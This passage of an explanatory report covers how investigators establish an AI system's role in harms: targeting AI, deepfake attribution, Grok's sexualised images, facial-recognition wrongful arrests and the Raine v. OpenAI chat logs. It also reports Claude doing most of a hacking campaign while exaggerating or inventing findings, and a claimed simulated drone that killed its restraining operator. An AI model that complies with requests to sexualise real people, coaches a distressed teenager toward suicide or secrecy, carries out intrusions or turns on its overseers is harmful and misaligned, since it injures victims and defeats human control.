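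Re-running the system also shows only the score it gives a person. Rotterdam selected some people at random and others through themed checks, so a person with a high score might have faced an investigation anyway. Only the case file would show why officials picked that person and what they did next.

The same test would be very informative for a military system. An examiner with the February 2026 version of Maven and its data could change the Minab building's label from a Revolutionary Guard facility to a school and generate the recommendations again. If the building was no longer on the list of first-day targets, the false label was the reason Maven recommended it. A language model may answer differently each time, so the examiner would repeat the request with each label. If the model classified the site as a valid target in 80 of 100 runs with the old label and in 20 of 100 with the correct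 one, RR would be 4 and PC 75%. The test would not show whether the officers would have attacked without the recommendation, so the examiner would need evidence from witnesses and logs.

Outsiders can almost never do any of this. They would need the exact version of the software, the video and database records it received, its users' settings and a log of what it displayed. Militaries classify all of these, and some may no longer exist, because developers replace models and live video may not have been saved. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that even for welfare systems, reporters in many places don't know what the inputs are. The main exception is a recovered drone. If its memory holds both the vision model and the last camera images, an examiner can remove a fuel tank from the picture and see whether the software still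 steers toward the same spot.

Amsterdam's arrangement could in principle work for a classified system. Outside reviewers would specify which inputs to change, and staff with security clearance would run the tests and return only the results. Lighthouse Reports notes that this requires some trust, since the city could have supplied false numbers. The reporters saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it repeated parts of its analysis. A military under investigation for killing civilians would have a much stronger motive than the city to return results that favored it.

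## Tracing fake voices and images to the tool that made them

Anyone who receives a fake recording or picture has a copy of the output, whereas a targeting system's output usually stays on a classified network. Investigators must still establish whether AI made the fake and, if so, which tool. A fake need not involve AI, since an impressionist can imitate a politician and an editor can splice real sentences into a false one. If AI did make it, the tool might be a commercial service that records each customer's requests, or free software on a laptop, which leaves no record with any company.

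### How analysts look for a source

Most analysts start with a detector, a machine-learning model trained on many real and synthetic files. It learns small differences between the two, such as in how hissing consonants sound, and scores each new file. The analyst decides what score is enough to call a file fake.

Generators also leave traces that differ from one product to the next. An analyst with samples from many generators can summarise each one's traces as a fingerprint and see which is closest to the suspect file. The analyst can't use this method to identify a generator they have never sampled, and may confuse two products built from the same components.

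A developer can make tracing easier by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find but people don't notice. Finding one is strong evidence of which tool made the file, but failing to find one means little because many tools don't add watermarks and editing or re-recording may destroy them.

Signed provenance data can also cover real material. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if someone alters the file or the record. The best-known standard is C2PA. The record is no help once someone removes it from the file, and the human rights group WITNESS, in *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI*, expects that much online content will always lack traceable provenance. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen, so a fake image displayed there can end up in a file with a valid signature.

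The remaining method is to find out through ordinary reporting who posted the file first, who paid for it and whether an original exists. It is slow, but it can lead to a person, which analysis of the file alone rarely does.

### What a detector's flag is worth

A developer could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 90% of fakes and clears 95% of real recordings, even if most of the recordings it flags are real. Suppose an election monitor runs the detector on 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. It catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real recordings. Only 90 of the 585 flagged recordings, about 15%, are fake.

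The same detector is far more useful on material that is already suspicious. If half of the 10,000 recordings were fake, the detector would flag 4,500 fakes and 250 real recordings, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If an equally good one with unrelated errors checked the 585 flagged recordings, it would flag 81 of the fakes and about 25 of the real ones, so 77% of the recordings flagged by both would be fake. But if both detectors mistake the compression on phone calls for synthetic speech, the second will flag the same real recordings, and the share of fakes will stay near 15%.

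Mistakes of this kind are common in practice. Since 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspect files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders to forensic experts. WITNESS has also launched a regional version for Brazil's October 2026 elections. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reviews a year of the Force's cases. The cases show why detectors fail, but not how often they fail in general, because the review gives no error rate and people presumably send in the files they find difficult.

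Detectors do best on clear video of one person speaking to the camera. A video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture was too low in resolution for a conclusive result. A clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor, so it had lost its metadata and much of the fine detail that detectors use. Many detectors also look for faces, which makes them ineffective on explosions, fires and night-time operations, a serious gap for anyone investigating a strike.

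Audio gave the group the most trouble. Background noise and overlapping voices lowered the detectors' confidence, and the detectors were less accurate in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects because their training data lacked these languages and dialects. Finding no sign of AI also doesn't show that the right person is speaking, since the voice could be an impressionist's. The experts therefore compare the voice with authentic samples. In a case about the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team generated its own AI version of his voice and compared that with the leaked recording.

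In Georgia, a detector flagged a video submitted as evidence in a legal case against protesters. Experts found that the detector had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle, which were ordinary editing. A court that relied on the detector's score alone would have had a reason to throw out real footage.

### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that told them, in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, to save their vote for November. Four days later, the voice security company Pindrop published an analysis by its chief executive, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024).

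Pindrop's software divided the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second segments and scored each one from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score fell below the threshold of 0.3 and stayed there. Pindrop then compared the clip with 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems and reported a 99% likelihood that it came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, "or a TTS system using similar components". ElevenLabs' own public classifier gave a probability of 84%.

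The 99% is the software's own score, and the wording about similar components allows for another product. Pindrop also sells detection, and NBC New York described it as a rival AI firm, so it had something to gain from a confident answer. But it gave its answer before the public knew who had made the recording, and later evidence supported it. Fortune (2024) reported, citing an unnamed person, that ElevenLabs had traced the fake to its creator and suspended the account. In February NBC News found the maker, a New Orleans magician who said a Democratic operative had paid him, and reported that he had used ElevenLabs. A correct prediction is good evidence for a method, but one success doesn't establish how often the method is wrong.

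Investigators found the client another way, according to *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of the calls. Lingo said it had received them from Life Corp. In a response dated 7 February, more than two weeks before the magician's story appeared, Life Corp. named a sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and its client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

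Emails and payment records showed that Steve Kramer had written the script, including Biden's favourite word, "malarkey", and that his father had paid the magician $150. Kramer had deliberately chosen a caller ID number belonging to someone in the campaign to write in Biden's name. Voice Broadcasting had started 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m.

The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million, and Lingo settled for $1 million (WBUR, 2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he had admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in a civil case. He has refused to pay that or the fine, and called the suit a publicity stunt (Insurance Journal, *Political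 Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order*, 2025).

The FCC fined the consultant for the false caller ID, and it noted that this violation doesn't depend on what a call says. The fine therefore required no proof of AI, and could have been just as large if a human impressionist had recorded the message. To link the voice to ElevenLabs, the FCC cited only Pindrop's analysis and NBC News, not the company's records. The calls almost certainly used a synthetic voice, and ElevenLabs' software very likely made it. It is unknown how many people stayed home because of it, since 9,581 is the number of calls sent, not the number of voters who believed them.

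### Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok is made by xAI, which also owns X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered image publicly below it.

Outsiders could tie these images to Grok without a detector or a leak, because Grok's own account posted them, and the original photograph, the request, the image and the times of posting were all on one page. A single thread could therefore establish almost the whole chain of claims from the victim to the company. Publishing the image was itself the harm, so no officer had to act on the output for harm to occur.

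To measure the scale of the problem, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, without filtering for content, for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the main proportions. Bouchaud also matched images to the requests behind them. In some threads, teenage girls had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, other users had then asked for sexualised versions, and Grok had complied.

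Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) ran two AI models on 525,000 images and reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, and The Decoder reported its results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

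| Analysis | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |

CCDH's AI-assisted classification marked 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and applying that share to all the images gives about 3 million. It also found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to 23,338. Sampling error could move the 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is proportionally less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

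Definitions and classification errors could change the totals much more. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, so its total can include a woman who asked for a picture of herself on a beach. A classifier that wrongly marked one ordinary image in 1,000 as a sexualised child could add as many as 20 images to the 101, so a person has to check the flagged images before anyone publishes a total.

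Later writers dropped these limits. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls all the images deepfakes, though CCDH's definition didn't require an image to show a real person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and an image that CCDH counts as sexualised is not always illegal abuse material.

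Even so, the estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The Times' total averages 200,000 images a day. In a separate 24-hour count, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day. Grok almost certainly made sexualised images of people in very large numbers, and very likely made more than a million in under two weeks.

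X and xAI did not answer the Times' questions. Elon Musk, who controls both, wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he added that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors and that Grok made images only when users asked. TechRadar pointed out that nobody had alleged naked images of minors, since the complaints concerned bikinis and similar clothing. Grok did make images only when users asked, but each image required both the request and Grok, so both are causes even on the but-for test.

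X's changes are further evidence of how much the system's settings mattered. X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and announced a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing the following week. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Some of that fall may reflect a different group of users or more cautious requests, but a drop this steep suggests X could have prevented many of the images earlier.

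A chatbot's apology is not evidence that it caused a harm, because a language model will write a fluent apology whether or not the event happened. Several outlets quoted Grok's "apology" for an image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that Grok had generated the text at a user's request and that xAI had not posted it. The evidence in this case is the image and the thread around it.

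That evidence disappears quickly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that by 15 January only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. To use the rest as evidence, researchers would have needed to save copies earlier, with the usual safeguards for digital material. Access also depends on the platform. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the German group AlgorithmWatch.

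The investigators relied heavily on public posts, but users of Grok's separate app and website generate images in private. The results there were far more explicit. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found mostly nudity or sexual activity, but nobody outside the company can say what share of all private requests these conversations represent.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok.

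### The Slovak recording

An AI system's contribution is harder to prove when the harm lies in how an audience reacts to a fake. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. The pre-election silence had begun, which made it harder for the party and the press to respond.

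Both supposed speakers called the recording fake. People caught in a real conversation of this kind might say the same, but fact-checkers at the news agency AFP also reported signs of AI manipulation. The denials and AFP's findings together are enough to judge the recording fake. No public investigation has established who made it or with which tool, and unlike the robocall, it left no billing records for thousands of phone calls that a regulator could trace.

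Progressive Slovakia won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won about 23%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but the difference between the polls and the result doesn't measure the effect of the recording. People answer exit polls after they vote, so any votes the recording changed would affect the polls too.

Polls from before the recording are a better baseline but too imprecise. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for a party with 20% support. The recording could have lowered Progressive Slovakia's share by a whole point, around 30,000 votes, without a detectable change in the polls. The parties finished about 148,000 votes apart, so the recording would have had to move some 74,000 people directly from one to the other to change who came first. That seems a lot for two days, but nobody knows how many voters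 heard it, and other things happened in the same two days. There is no good evidence that a deepfake decided the election, or that it had no effect.

### Calling real evidence fake

Convincing fakes also give people an excuse to reject real recordings. Wojciak and anlen write that false claims of AI use are growing faster than AI manipulation, though they give no figures. President Trump created doubt about images of missile fragments in Minab by suggesting, without evidence, that they might be AI-generated.

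Detectors can make this easier. Suppose a government faces 20 authentic videos of abuse by its police, and uses the detector from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 5% of real files. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it does, the government can publish that result and invite people to doubt the rest.

Proving that a file is real takes more work than finding a flaw in a fake, because a detector that finds no traces of AI may have missed them. Investigators needed a native Spanish-speaking linguist to assess a disputed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales. The linguist recognised features of rhythm and grammar that helped to confirm it was authentic. Where possible, investigators also get the original file from the person who made it and look for other recordings of the same event.

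The case for American responsibility in Minab would hold even without any photographs of fragments, because it also rests on satellite images, video and the military's own preliminary inquiry.

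## Chat logs, police files and court disclosure

Grok posted its images publicly, but most systems show their output to a single user, such as a teenager talking to a chatbot or a detective viewing a list of faces. Copies may remain on the user's device, in an agency's files and on the developer's servers. Outsiders get these copies in five main ways.

| Route | What it yields | What is usually missing | How to check it |
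|---|---|---|---|
| A victim's device or account | The conversation as the user saw it | Deleted chats, hidden instructions, the model version | Compare the device with an export from the account and the developer's copy |
| Public-records request | Search logs, arrest reports, policies | Names, images, searches nobody logged | Match case numbers with court records |
| Criminal defence file | Police reports, warrant papers, sometimes the search result | Confidence scores, other candidates | Compare it with body-camera video and testimony |
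| Court-ordered disclosure | Internal documents, sworn testimony | Sealed material, records that nobody asked for | Question the people who wrote the documents |
| The developer's own report | A summary of what users did | The log itself, the victims' names | Look for traces that victims or other investigators hold |

A screenshot is the weakest form of chat log because anyone can change the text of a web page before capturing it. An export that an independent examiner downloads from the account is better, and a matching copy from the developer is better still. A second copy also helps when a company wrongly denies having a record, as Tesla did in the Benavides case.

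### Robert Williams in Detroit

On 9 January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a Detroit shop 15 months earlier. He was innocent, and they held him for about 30 hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false facial recognition match. Williams first saw the match in jail, when officers questioning him showed him a sheet with a security camera still and his old driving licence photograph. Most of the police file came out through a lawsuit in which the ACLU represented him.

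On 8 March 2019, a detective requested a search for a match to a dim, blurry still in which a baseball cap hid part of the thief's face. The Michigan State Police ran the search, and their "Investigative Lead Report" naming Williams entered Detroit's file on 11 March. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams by the ACLU, describes what the report contained. The matching picture came from an expired licence, and his newer licence photograph, also on file, had not come up as a likely match. The report gave no confidence score and no other candidates. A prominent warning stated that the result was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest.

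The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that a state examiner picked Williams out of hundreds of photographs that the software had returned as possible matches.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Bussa could not get the shop's employees to look at photographs. On 30 July he arranged for a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, to look at six photographs. Another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. She compared the photographs with a still from the video and chose Williams.

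Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day, stating that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. He did not disclose that she had never seen the thief in person, that the still was poor or that the matching licence had expired. A magistrate approved the warrant.

This account comes from one side's lawyers, but the city had to hand over the lead report and an internal memorandum on the false arrest, and officers testified under oath. The police chief at the time had called Bussa's work "clearly sloppy". Detroit settled the case for $300,000 in June 2024.

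Nothing else connected Williams to the theft, so the police would almost certainly not have arrested him without the search. The software's output contributed to the arrest on all three tests of causation, and so did the mistakes of the examiner and the detectives. The company whose algorithm returned Williams's photograph is harder to identify. Both police forces had contracts with DataWorks, whose program runs other companies' algorithms. DataWorks recommended an algorithm from either Rank One Computing or NEC, so a DataWorks contract alone would not establish whose was used.

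The contractor's choice was not independent of the facial recognition match, because the software searches for people who resemble the culprit, and a witness is more likely to pick an innocent person who does. Suppose there is an even chance that the software has found the culprit, and that a witness would pick the culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, picking the suspect raises the chance that he is guilty from 50% to about 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the chance rises only to about 55%.

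The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Detroit police to have independent evidence before they arrest someone whom facial recognition has suggested as a suspect. According to the ACLU's (2024) summary of the terms, officers also may not tell a witness about a match or put the photograph that the software found into the lineup.

### When the police file leaves the software out

Williams's file mentioned facial recognition, but police often leave it out of their records. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on arrest records from more than 1,000 investigations, supplied by 30 of the more than 100 police departments that reporters asked. The reporters compared these records with court files and contacted defendants and their lawyers. Officers had often written that they identified a suspect "through investigative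 means", or had credited a witness or another officer. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, added a message to every facial recognition search result telling officers not to document the lead.

Miami police logged 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, but only one in 16 of the people arrested, about 12, were told about the searches. The true share may be somewhat different because the reporters could not reach everyone and officers used some of the searches to find a known suspect's social media accounts.

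A police report that doesn't mention the software is therefore very weak evidence that officers did not use it, just as Microsoft's first review was weak evidence about the use of Azure. Sometimes another document supplies the missing information. A Louisiana detective swore that a "credible source" had pointed him to Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and spent six days in jail. Reid's own lawyer told him about the facial recognition search. Fortune (2023) reported that the lawyer who later sued for Reid cited an internal email about the arrest, in which a deputy chief wrote that staff had again been reminded to find additional evidence when using the technology.

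Mention of the software can also be lost before a case reaches the police. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". Williams spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler accuse the police of concealing the software from the court, but officers in those two counties may not have known about it.

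A court order doesn't guarantee disclosure either. In June 2023, appeal judges in New Jersey ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of armed robbery, was entitled to information about the search that had helped to identify him. He had asked for the algorithm's error rate and the full list of possible matches. But New York's police, who had run the search for their New Jersey colleagues, declined to provide the information. Prosecutors then reduced the charges. Arteaga, who maintains his innocence, had spent four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to get home to his children. A plea like this usually ends any examination of the software.

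When a court clears someone, it may order the police to erase the record of the case. This protects an innocent person's reputation but can remove the best evidence of the software's role. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) includes among its illustrations a police report that should have been erased, about a man who was wrongly arrested.

Disclosure laws seem to help. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since a state law began requiring it in 2022.

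### How often it happens

In a January 2025 investigation, the Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. Fifteen of the 23 (65%) had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One such arrest was enough to count a department, so the figure doesn't measure the share of arrests made this way. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also differ from the rest.

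The Post counted at least eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. Yu and Wessler's 2026 list has 14. It omits one of the Post's eight, Jason Vernau, probably because it covers only erroneous matches. The software correctly identified Vernau in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. The match still contributed to his arrest because it gave police his name.

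Christopher Gatlin's case shows how much a defence lawyer can uncover. Police in the St. Louis area arrested him in 2021 for an attack on a security guard, and the complaint stated only that he "has been identified". His public defender noticed a mention of facial recognition in the police report. Months later, an officer said in a deposition that he had filmed the photo lineup. The victim had a brain injury and remembered little. In the video, he first leaned toward choosing another man, then settled on Gatlin after a detective prompted him to think again. The judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail.

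Several newer cases are in the courts. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent five or six months in jail, depending on the account, over a bank fraud in North Dakota. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* cites charging documents, supplied by her lawyer, that show the Fargo police had used facial recognition. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete". Lipps has sued the city and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child in a city he says he had never visited (ACLU, *First Amended Complaint*, 2026).

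The most important recent ruling came in November 2026, in a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters, a federal judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found good reason to think that the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This is a provisional finding that the omission was a but-for cause of the warrant. The judge has allowed the case to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The Post had already found four arrests in Florence that rested on uncorroborated matches.

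### Raine v. OpenAI

The effect of words on someone's state of mind is harder to trace than an arrest, even with a complete record of the words, because officials have to write down the decisions behind an arrest. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices, and in August they sued its developer, OpenAI. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in the *First Amended Complaint* that the company's role would have stayed hidden if his parents had not found the conversations.

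The lawyers quote conversations that began with schoolwork in September 2024 and turned to his distress that autumn. They allege that the chatbot later discussed methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI has relied on the same chat history in its defence, which is strong evidence that the logs are authentic.

According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of those, 181 were flagged with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

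The lawyers present these scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded while Raine was alive. But an extract from Tech Policy Press shows the same figures in the original complaint, which was filed before the family would normally have had access to OpenAI's internal records through the court. The lawyers may have run the chats through OpenAI's moderation tool themselves, since outside developers can use it. If so, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected, and its internal records would be needed to establish what it did detect and whether anyone saw a warning.

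An image that Raine uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. This score supports the family's argument that the safeguard was defective, but weakens their argument that it alerted OpenAI that day.

The count of 1,275 also needs care, because it may include replies that urged Raine to call a suicide helpline. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats showed that the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' figures can be correct, but OpenAI said it had filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't judge how representative either side's examples are.

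OpenAI also pointed out that Raine had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. This history is relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but less relevant to whether the replies contributed, because someone already at risk may be especially easy to influence.

A complete log records what Raine and the system wrote, in what order and when. It doesn't show which replies he believed, what happened away from the screen or what he would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation. People who knew him may have some of that evidence, which could explain why OpenAI reportedly requested a list of those who attended his memorial (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*). The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

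The amended complaint, filed in October 2025, adds an allegation that OpenAI relaxed safeguards in the months before the death (summarised in TIME by Ostrovsky, 2025). The lawyers cite an instruction from May 2024 to keep talking to users who raised suicide, and a change in February 2025 that removed the subject from the list of disallowed content. They say Raine's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The growth might have had other causes, including his worsening condition. An examiner could replay the conversations under the earlier rules to see whether the replies would have differed, but no test could show how Raine would have responded to them.

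ChatGPT almost certainly wrote the replies quoted in the complaint, and their content makes it plausible that they contributed to his death. This is most plausible for the last exchanges, when, according to the complaint, the chatbot answered practical questions about his plans. It is unknown whether he would have lived without them, and no court appears to have ruled on that by early December 2026. OpenAI faces many more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on one day in October.

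### When the developer is almost the only witness

Victims of a hacker who uses a chatbot don't have the chat log, and the hacker has reason to hide it, so the log has to come from the developer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It said it had discovered the campaign itself in September, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

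Anthropic named no victims and published no logs. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that it had left out indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Without this evidence, nobody outside Anthropic could test the attribution to China or learn what the 80 to 90% figure measured. Even if software carried out that share of the steps, people may have taken the most important ones.

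Anthropic had little reason to invent a crime committed with its own product, but its report also advertised how capable the product was. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, which makes the account somewhat more credible. But it had to correct its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second, and readers had no logs to check either version against.

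Anthropic's claim that someone used Claude in attempted break-ins is very likely true, because Anthropic had the records and was admitting something unwelcome. The evidence for who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude did comes almost entirely from Anthropic's own account.

Outsiders had better evidence in a later case. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, had found a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government agencies. Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts involved. Because Gambit had recovered the conversations before Anthropic confirmed the misuse, the conversations and Anthropic's statement could be checked against each other. To establish how much damage Claude's output did, an investigator would still need to match the commands in those conversations with records from the agencies'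 servers.

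## When AI was wrongly blamed or its part was missed

### Malware without a victim

Gambit Security had a hacker's conversations with Claude and knew which agencies he had attacked. Six months earlier, on 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", but it had not found a victim. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock contained fixed prompts, which it sent to an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model wrote short scripts, and the program ran them to list a computer's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them.

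Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own. They had built it to demonstrate what a language model could do in an attack and had uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the prototype doesn't work outside a laboratory.

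ESET had good evidence that PromptLock existed but no evidence that it had caused harm. The company had called it a proof of concept from the start and had not seen it used in any attack. On 3 September, ESET added the academic study to its post but maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is defensible as a description of the code, but many readers will take "ransomware" to imply a criminal and a victim, and there was neither.

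OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) reports a later, real attack in which an agent run by a language model broke in through a software flaw, stole credentials and encrypted or deleted records in working databases. The prototype had been a fair warning, but anyone who counted it as an attack in 2025 was mistaken.

### Gangs that use AI and attacks that use AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) made a different mistake. It reported that "AI-enabled" groups were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, a security company.

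The figure of 2,272 is the sum of all the attacks they list for eight groups, from LockBit's 815 to Funksec's 74. Once they had classed a group as a user of AI, they counted all its attacks. The evidence for the classification was sometimes slight. They counted 314 attacks by Akira in 2024, but the web page they cite describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

The total is also doubtful. A later table gives yearly figures for ten groups, and the 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The "recorded" attacks therefore seem to be only those by these ten groups. The table's heading also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

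A gang that uses AI may not use it in every attack. If the eight groups had used it in one attack out of 20, about 114 attacks, or 4% of the total, would have involved AI.

The wording became stronger as the figure spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its summary stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

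Specialists objected that the MIT Sloan paper did not explain how its authors knew AI was involved, and that some of the malware it mentioned had been inactive for years, according to Techzine. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in 2025 and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The withdrawal doesn't mean that criminals rarely used AI, because the authors had not measured how often it was used.

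### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain about a drone ordered to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone killed the operator who was holding it back, then began destroying the tower the operator used to communicate with it (DefenseScoop, 2023). The society published a summary of the talk on its website.

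Even in that version, the killing was simulated and nobody was hurt. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* reported it as a real death. Tuquero (2023) reports in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, a PolitiFact fact-check, that an Instagram video claimed a drone in training "had a mind of its own".

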